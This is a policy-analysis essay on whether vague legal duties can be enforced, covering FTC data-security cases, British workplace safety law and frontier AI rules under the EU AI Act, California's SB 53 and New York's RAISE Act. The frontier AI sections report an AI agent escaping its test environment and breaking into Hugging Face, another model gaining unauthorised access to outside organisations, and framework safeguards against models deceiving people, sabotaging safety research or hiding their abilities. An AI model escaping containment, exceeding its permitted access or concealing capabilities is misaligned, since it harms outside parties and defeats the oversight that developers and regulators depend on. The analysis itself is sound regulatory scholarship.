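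Incidents can create similar pressure inside a firm. American states began requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches in the early 2000s, and Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees credited those laws with getting senior managers' attention, since a breach that used to stay in the IT department now meant letters to thousands of people. The information still has to reach someone who must act on it, and Capita's test reports did not.

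## "Enforceable": what a regulator has to prove

Paper compliance is a safe strategy only if nobody can prove that the papers are empty. Whether a regulator can prove it depends partly on how vague the duty is, but also on four questions about the case it would have to bring:

1. Did the firm have fair notice, meaning that it could have known its conduct might break the law?
2. Who carries the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced?
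3. Can the regulator see the evidence?
4. Does a remedy follow, and can someone check whether the firm carried it out?

A duty is enforceable if the regulator can answer all four questions, even if it lacks the staff or the will to enforce the duty. Two American data security cases, decided three years apart, concern the first and last questions. British workplace safety law handles the second in an unusual way.

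### Wyndham: a vague law can give fair notice

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security under a ban on "unfair" business practices. In 1914 a Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices but decided against it, reasoning that people could always invent new ones. In 2005 the FTC began using the ban against companies that failed to protect customers' data from hackers.

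One of them was Wyndham, a hotel group. In 2008 and 2009 hackers broke into its systems three times and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the FTC, hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and the user name and password for one hotel's system, made by Micros, were both "micros". Wyndham also failed to check its network for the malware used in the earlier attacks.

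Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, an appeals court, rejected the argument. It reasoned that the notice a company is owed depends on who interprets the law. If judges defer to an agency's reading, the company must be able to learn that reading with "ascertainable certainty", because an agency may choose any reasonable reading and may change it after an election. If judges interpret the statute themselves, the company only has to be able to foresee that a court could find against it. By the court's count, Wyndham had insisted seven times that there was no FTC reading to defer to, so the court applied the second standard, which requires less notice.

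The statute's test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The court read this as a comparison of the likely harm with the cost of better security. It conceded that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company has no right to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

Wyndham was an easy case. The FTC had accused the company of having no firewall at all at critical points, and the judges thought that the company's position should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack. The FTC had published a security guidebook in 2007, and its 2006 complaint against a card processor, CardSystems, listed five kinds of failure, all with close counterparts at Wyndham.

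The court ruled at an early stage, when it had to take the FTC's allegations as true, so it did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. The judges asked how a private company in 2008 would have known to read FTC complaints. The FTC answered that a careful general counsel follows what the agency does, but that doesn't help small firms, such as a single motel, that have no general counsel.

### LabMD: a vague order can fail

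LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, a file-sharing program was installed on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

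An FTC administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved likely harm. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The order was to last at least 20 years.

The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) struck down the FTC's order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security could be an unfair practice, so they did not contradict the Wyndham ruling. They objected to the order because they thought a command with penalties of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day of a continuing violation, had to state clearly what it forbade or required.

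The court illustrated the problem by imagining the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC alleges that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, *x*, and calls an expert who testifies that every reasonable programme has it. LabMD calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, and the FTC needs "clear and convincing" proof, so it loses. If the judge ordered *x* anyway, the FTC could return for *y* and then *z*, until the court was in effect running the company.

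The example is persuasive for borderline cases, but the court treated it as if it covered every case. If LabMD had put patient records on a public website with no password, the FTC could easily have found an expert to call that unreasonable, and LabMD would have struggled to find one to defend it. Judges also decide what was reasonable in ordinary negligence suits, where experts often disagree, but there the claimant only has to show that negligence is more likely than not, and the judge looks back at one event.

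The same court had allowed a comparable phrase to be enforced in another case. An injunction barred some sellers of dietary supplements from making weight-loss claims without "competent and reliable scientific evidence", and a trial judge held them in contempt. According to the Department of Justice (2020), the appeals court found that the sellers had waived their argument that the injunction was ambiguous. The case therefore gives regulators little to rely on, since it shows only that a vague order can be enforced when nobody challenges its wording in time.

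The judges in LabMD's case described a narrow order they might have accepted, which would have required the firm to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. Such an order specifies a step that the statute does not, whereas an order to be reasonable only repeats, with a larger penalty, the duty the firm has already failed to meet.

### How the FTC rewrote its orders

*New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020) describes changes the FTC made while Smith headed its consumer protection bureau. Seven orders announced in 2019 named specific safeguards, required more evidence from the outside assessors who check a company's security programme, and made senior officers certify compliance every year.

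The FTC's *Decision and Order* against DealerBuilt, a supplier of software to car dealers, is one of the seven. It forbids the company to hold personal data at all unless it runs a security programme, which answers the Eleventh Circuit's complaint that LabMD's order contained no prohibition. The programme must include:

- encryption of all social security numbers and financial account information
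- a scan for vulnerabilities every four months and a simulated attack every year
- database access only from approved internet addresses, and only for staff who need it
- yearly training for all employees

An inspector can check each of these, though the training item will only produce a completion record. Some general words remain, such as "qualified" in the duty to appoint a qualified employee to run the programme. The main duty no longer includes the word "reasonably" and now requires a programme that "protects" the data. Read literally, any failure to protect the data would be a violation, which is stricter than the wording the court struck down.

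Assessors may no longer base any finding solely on what managers tell them. The case of Scott Zuckerman shows why. His company SpyFone sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, and a 2021 FTC order banned him from that business and required security assessments of his other ventures. In March 2023, FTC staff told him that his first assessment was insufficient because the assessor had relied only on "mere attestations", though even that assessment had found gaps. He hired a second assessor, who judged an improved programme adequate by February 2024. The remedy took more than two years to work, and it worked only because someone at the FTC read the first assessment critically.

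DealerBuilt and Zuckerman both agreed to their orders, so neither case tested whether the new wording would survive a challenge like LabMD's. A law journal post, *New and improved*, raises this question. Lawyers also disagree about how specific the orders have become. Alston & Bird report that in June 2026 the FTC gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company that had exposed the data of more than 10 million students. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* criticizes the proposed version for being written "in generalities", while settlements with three states named particular controls and brought $5.1 million in penalties.

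### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British employers must ensure their workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase is about as vague as LabMD's order, yet the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main safety regulator in Great Britain, takes employers to court under it every year.

The usual reading comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and must do so before any accident. The employer may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk far smaller.

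The test is deliberately weighted towards safety. Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would prevent harm worth £20,000 over its lifetime (invented figures). On a straight comparison of costs and benefits, the employer could leave it off. Under *Edwards* the employer almost certainly has to fit it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the guard cost £2 million, the employer could refuse. The court set no ratio, so arguable cases usually fall somewhere between those figures.

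The duty is unusual because the accused has to prove that it met the standard. The prosecution first has to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the employer exposed someone to a risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the prosecution need not also prove exactly what the employer should have done. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the employer then has to show that it is more likely than not that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

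Approved codes of practice supply much of the detail. The HSE issues them with the government's consent, on subjects such as dangerous machinery. Breaking a code is not an offence, but if an employer did not follow a relevant part of one, the court will treat the matter as proved against the employer unless it is satisfied that the employer met the duty some other way. Harmonised standards in EU product law, by contrast, create a presumption in favour of a manufacturer who follows them. In practice, an employer who follows a code is in a similarly strong position, because the HSE tells employers that this is normally enough.

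The European Commission thought the British phrase was too lenient. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), it argued that a 1989 directive obliged employers to ensure safety outright, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable events, and that Britain had added an excuse based on cost. Britain replied that its employers were liable unless they could prove a narrow defence. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in 2007. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive.

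### The conviction record

The HSE brought 216 prosecutions in 2022/23 and had a 94% conviction rate, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. In 2024/25 it completed 246 prosecutions and won convictions in 96% of them. In July 2026 it reported 250 prosecutions, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines for the latest 12 months, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). Cases without a conviction therefore rose from about 10 in 2024/25 to about 30 in the latest 12 months.

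These rates make the duty look easier to enforce than it is, because they count guilty pleas, cover only the cases the HSE chose to bring, and include prosecutions under much more precise regulations. They still show that courts regularly convict employers in a system built around a vague phrase.

It is harder to say whether the duty saves lives. Elliott and Appleby's *Legislation and proportionality* reports that work killed more than 650 people a year in the UK when the Act became law and now kills fewer than 200. It credits the Act with part of the fall but allows that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain has closed most of its coal mines since 1974, for example, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of those closures from the effect of the law.

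### The same two experts in a British court

Suppose the HSE has proved that a press could have crushed a worker's hand. Its expert testifies that a sensor to stop the press was reasonably practicable, and the employer's equally qualified expert disagrees. If the jury cannot choose between them, it should convict, because the employer has failed to prove its defence. In the Eleventh Circuit's example, the same tie meant that the FTC lost. "Reasonable" is equally vague in both courts, but the side with the burden of proof loses when that vagueness leaves the court undecided.

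The burden of proof is only part of the explanation. A British court judges past conduct at one workplace and can impose a fine without telling the employer how to run the business for the next 20 years. When the HSE wants something changed, an inspector who has seen the workplace can issue an improvement notice that identifies the breach and sets a deadline, then return to check. The HSE issued about 3,200 of these notices in 2024/25, 13 for every prosecution. The FTC's newer orders are more like these notices than like its order against LabMD.

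The evidence is also easier to get. Inspectors can enter a workplace without an appointment and see a missing guard. This advantage shrinks as the harm becomes less visible. According to Gordons, work-related stress is one of the HSE's priorities, but in those cases the regulator may struggle even to prove the risk, which it must do before the employer has to prove anything.

### Is the reversed burden fair to small employers?

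A large company has safety managers, files and money for experts. The owner of a small workshop may have none of these and still has to prove a negative in a criminal court. A safety lawyer's column in the trade magazine SHP (2023) calls the provision "widely misunderstood". The law also makes little allowance for a small firm's budget. The HSE weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk, not against what the employer can afford, whereas the British data protection regulator took Capita's resources into account.

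Within months of the Act, an MP, Mr Skeet, raised the general objection and asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that employers would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). An employer who has done that can explain the decision, which a prosecutor would have to reconstruct from outside. The Court of Justice later used a similar argument about who has the information when it made organisations prove that their data security was appropriate.

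Walker's reply is sound but limited, and two later developments weaken it. In 2002 the Court of Appeal accepted that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the offences did not carry a prison sentence, but in 2008 Parliament made most of them punishable by prison. Employers with fewer than five staff also do not have to write down their risk assessments, so the smallest firms may lack the record that would help them.

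The codes do more to make the arrangement fair. A workshop owner who follows the free code on machinery will rarely have to argue about gross disproportion. Where no such code exists, a small firm has to prove that it met a standard nobody has described, and the objection to the reversed burden seems right.

### Four duties compared

| | EU data security (GDPR) | EU product safety | British workplace safety | AI literacy |
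|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair notice** | Good for gross failures, from guidance and past fines; poor in the middle | Good where a harmonised standard exists | Good where a code covers the hazard | Poor: no required level and no decided cases |
| **Burden of proof** | The organisation must show that its security was appropriate | The manufacturer must document safety; if it followed a standard, the authority must rebut the presumption | The prosecutor proves the risk; the employer proves that it could not reasonably do more | The Act does not reverse it, so probably on the authority |
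| **Visible evidence** | Mostly after a breach, from logs and test reports | Authorities can test products, but fraud in a factory can stay hidden | Often visible on a visit, except for slow or mental harm | Training records; no validated test of workers' skills |
| **Checkable remedy** | A fine, or an order to make specific changes | A recall or a sales ban | A notice with a deadline and a return visit, or a fine | Depends on national law; an order to train staff can be met with a certificate |

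Reversing the burden of proof would do little to help enforce the AI literacy duty. A company would produce its training attendance list, which might well be enough now that the law sets no required level of literacy. Unless the company also had to test its staff, the authority would know no more than before about what they can do.

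## Vague terms in frontier AI law

Companies that build the most capable AI models have greater duties to the public than employers, who can answer questions about AI literacy with an attendance list. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to the models themselves, but the EU's duties on these companies still depend on words such as "state of the art", "adequate" and "appropriate". California and New York instead require each developer to write its own safety rules, which the state then enforces.

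### Four duties in Article 55

The EU AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has to:

- evaluate it with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes having testers try to make it misbehave
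- assess and mitigate the systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware behind it

The duty to mitigate the risks matters most, and it is the only one of these duties with no qualifying word. Read literally, it could mean that a provider complies by making a catastrophe slightly less likely, or that no provider complies while any risk remains.

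Few companies have these duties. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. On Kaplow's account, a vague standard costs little when it applies to so few companies. The chairs also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations, which only a handful of models passed when the Act became law, might soon become unsuitable.

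### What the Code means by "appropriate"

The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who are independent experts, wrote its safety and security chapter. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate", a term the GDPR leaves undefined.

An "appropriate" measure is one that is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It can be a best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. A best practice is whatever the providers of models with systemic risk accept as working best. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

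These definitions rank the terms but don't specify which rank a provider must reach. Under the preamble, appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code explicitly sets the state of the art as the standard for several tasks, including model evaluations and tests of whether safeguards work.

A developer that signs the Code has to go beyond generally accepted good practice, whereas the medical device standard on risk management lets a manufacturer stop there. If one company has found a much better way to test for dangerous capabilities and has not published it, the others fall short of the forefront of the field without knowing it. Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to share evaluation methods, and the signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that could spread such knowledge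 if companies are willing to share it.

A signatory to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable", and the company sets the criteria itself. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also add an "appropriate" safety margin and justify the result to the AI Office. So in the EU too, a developer is judged first against its own text, though a regulator can reject the reasoning behind it.

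| Duty in Article 55 | Most exact requirement in the Code | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Whether the methods were at the forefront |
| Mitigate systemic risks | Define at least one measurable tier above the model's level | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether the model's involvement led to the harm |
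| Protect the model | Plan for attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million | Which other attackers to expect |

The deadlines are precise rules. A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of its model's involvement, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The description of the attackers is the most useful entry for a security engineer, who can hire ten people to attempt a break-in and see how far they get. There is no equivalent for the risks that the model itself poses, so there are fewer exact figures for the greatest dangers.

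### Who may evaluate a model

The Code's requirements for evaluators are more like the credential requirements for building inspectors than the checks on pilots. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk, such as biology for biological weapons. Samwald and colleagues list three "indicative" qualifications: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is widely used or peer-reviewed; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. If a field is too new for these, equivalent study or experience in a neighbouring field is enough.

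The team also needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. It also calls for enough computing power to repeat tests and engineers to fix bugs that make a model score too low.

None of this shows that the team can find a dangerous capability when there is one. An evaluation team qualifies on its members' CVs, whereas a medical laboratory in the United States has to identify samples whose contents an examiner already knows.

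A developer must use independent external evaluators as well as its own team. "Independent" is one of the better-defined words in the chapter. The evaluators may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach their conclusions free of its control. By contrast, a manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that checks its breast implants. The external evaluators need "significant" expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security.

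A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the whole process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. The developer decides who is "adequately qualified", and nobody outside the company sees which applicants it turned down unless the AI Office asks.

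### What signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Article 55 binds signatories and non-signatories equally if they supply such models in the EU. Signing changes how a company proves that it complied. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

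Signing the Code gives developers weaker protection than following a harmonised standard, because it carries no legal presumption of compliance. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. California law provides one route for this, because it requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry best practice.

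### The AI Office's first months

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to request documents, obtain access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

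The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

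The first dispute is about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

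On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had issued no fine or finding by then.

Lawyers are arguing about whether the Act applies to these cases at all, not about the meaning of "state of the art". The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission's side argues that Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, a provider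 could have a model dangerous enough to attack other companies and owe no duty under Article 55 until it decided to sell it.

Critics have mostly attacked the Office's size. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of that unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the recruiting difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities.

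If the duties apply to 5 to 15 providers, 36 people amount to two to seven per provider, far more attention than any data protection authority can give a typical firm. But the work is harder, and it recurs because providers must send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside scientists, supports the Office.

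If a formal investigation opens in December, it will come about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Whether that is slow depends on the comparison. The British regulator needed more than two years to fine Capita. But Capita was still running its network by then, whereas an AI developer may have replaced the model in question several times.

### California and New York: the developer's own words

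California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk numerically, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

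The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and managing the risks of using a model internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require a particular approach to any topic. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

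The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts could have defined "unreasonable" over time, as British judges did with "reasonably practicable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows California's approach.

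| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Benchmark | The developer's published framework | The developer's published framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

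The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to follow the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

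### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 holds developers to the promises in their own frameworks, which gives them an incentive to promise less. If two developers each give outside experts five days to test a new model, one that promised 20 working days has broken the law, while one that promised only to "involve external experts where useful" has not. The FTC's power over "deceptive" practices has long given companies the same incentive when they write privacy policies.

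Defenders of the approach can point out that a developer must address all ten topics, review its framework every year, and publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Journalists and rivals can read the framework and embarrass a company that makes empty promises. But this works only on companies that mind the embarrassment, and a promise to use "industry-leading" methods doesn't look empty to most readers.

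One dispute has already shown how the incentive works. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it chose to treat as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. At "High" risk, the framework calls for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had violated SB 53.

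OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and added a clarification to the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model can also work on its own over long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI has no robust way to measure that ability and that companies tend not to keep commitments that would delay a release.

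OpenAI's position has some merit, because it applied the "High" label as a precaution, and companies will take fewer precautions if each one triggers a full set of legal duties. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, was the first to interpret it, and presented its interpretation when it released the product. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not tell them to do the same with a framework, and judges tend to read laws that impose penalties in favour of the accused. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so a watchdog that disagrees with OpenAI's reading cannot use the law to take the question to a judge.

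The episode supports the objection in another way. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI only because its framework tied specific safeguards to a specific level of risk. If the framework had promised "suitable safeguards", they would have had no specific commitment to check.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in figures how much risk they would tolerate, to name the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks not yet identified.

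Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion from its competitors. This matters for the Code of Practice because its definition of best practice depends on what providers accept. The result depends on whether criteria from older industries suit AI. The scores also measure documents rather than conduct, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document and changing nothing else.

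*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used companies' public disclosures to score how well 16 of them had kept promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, so some that scored zero may protect their weights without disclosing how. An AI Office inspector could check by asking for their records.

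The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, has a panel of experts grade companies on a wider range of evidence, including policies, test results and a survey. In its July 2025 index, the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. Expert grades are partly opinion, but the three exercises used different methods, and the typical company did poorly in each.

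### A capability the evaluators missed

The Code asks evaluators to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Evaluators under-elicit a model when they stop before drawing out everything it can do, for instance by not giving it better tools or more time, and so report it as weaker than it is.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous once it can solve 50 of 100 difficult hacking tasks. Its evaluators get the model to solve 44, and the developer releases it. Two months later a university group lets the same model work for longer with better tools, and it solves 63. (All the figures are invented.)

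The miss alone does not prove a breach, because the clause is an obligation of means, which requires the developer to minimise a risk but not to eliminate it. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly when it held that a successful hack does not prove that security was inappropriate. The AI Office would first check the records for how many days the evaluators had, whether they tested the version with the fewest safeguards, what their qualifications were and whether outsiders took part. If the team had only eight days, the developer would have to explain why that was enough.

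Suppose all of that is in order. The case then depends on when the university's method became available.

| When the better method became available | Did the developer fall short? |
|---|---|
| Most developers already used it before the test | Yes, because it was below even best practice |
| Researchers had published it a month before the test | Arguable: the method was at the forefront, but few people had tried it |
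| Only a competitor had it, in secret | By the letter of the definition perhaps, but the developer had no fair notice |
| The university invented it after the release | No |

In the middle rows, the AI Office and the developer would each have an expert. The Office has a better argument under another clause, which required the developer to leave a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The developer left a margin of six tasks. If its last two models each turned out to solve about 15 more tasks than its own evaluators had found, that margin was plainly too small, and the Office could prove it from the company's own files without settling where the forefront of research lay. Capita lost its argument over "appropriate" in a similar way, because its own testers had already reported the weakness.

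The developer's next steps are clearer than whether it did anything wrong. It must update its report to the AI Office within a "reasonable" time, reassess the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission can order such measures without first proving that the evaluators were careless.

Under SB 53, the outcome on the same facts depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If the developer promised a margin of 15 tasks, it broke the law by releasing the model at 44. If it promised to "account for uncertainty in our evaluations", it probably complied. A safety report that described the model as below the threshold would have been wrong, but the good-faith exception would cover an honest mistake. Unless someone was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the miss as an incident.

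In OpenAI's summer incident, unlike in this case, people noticed warning signs. An internal team saw models reaching the internet from their test environment in late May, and staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring alert in June (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several missed warnings. Under the Code, it is much easier to fault a developer for continuing after a warning than for missing a capability that nobody had seen. But Article 55 clearly applies to the developer in the invented case, which had put its model on the market, while OpenAI can argue that a test of an internal model falls outside the Act.

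## Ways to write a frontier AI requirement that can be enforced

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit for catastrophic risk every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) surveyed American laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and found no authority in SB 315 that would decide who is competent.

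### Five approaches and their defenders

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed case for starting with broad principles. It proposes that the law require developers, for example, to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and that regulators supervise them unusually closely. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent outsiders would test the models.

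In 2024, Schuett and colleagues based their argument mainly on who has the knowledge to write a good rule. A lawmaker has to know which conduct reduces the risk, and they thought nobody knew this for most safety practices. They described model evaluation as more art than science. The hardest part is drawing out everything a model can do, and the best technique differs from model to model, so a developer's own staff know most about it. A regulator with limited expertise can still judge a company's reasons for its method, which is easier than prescribing one. They also assume that the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

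Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices and concluded that duties to report information could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They thought duties to evaluate models should stay abstract "for now", even in technical standards. They expected the law to become more rule-based as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise.

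The proposal acknowledges that if developers' interests differ from the public's, lawmakers may prefer rules, because companies will interpret principles in their own favour, or principles, because companies will look for loopholes in rules. It depends on close supervision to solve this problem, since without a supervisor each company decides for itself what is acceptable under a principle.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends the same approach for the United Kingdom, with a regulator that can adapt the rules before they become too rigid. Some work from 2026 is more willing to specify details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) criticises the EU's code of practice for asking developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and proposes a scale of access levels. Kalkar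 and colleagues propose that a standards body separate the criteria evaluators can already measure reliably from those they cannot. Evaluators would have to apply the measurable criteria now, and further duties would follow as methods improved. This seems the better way to use the 2024 argument, because regulators can be specific about one requirement even when they don't know enough to be specific about another.

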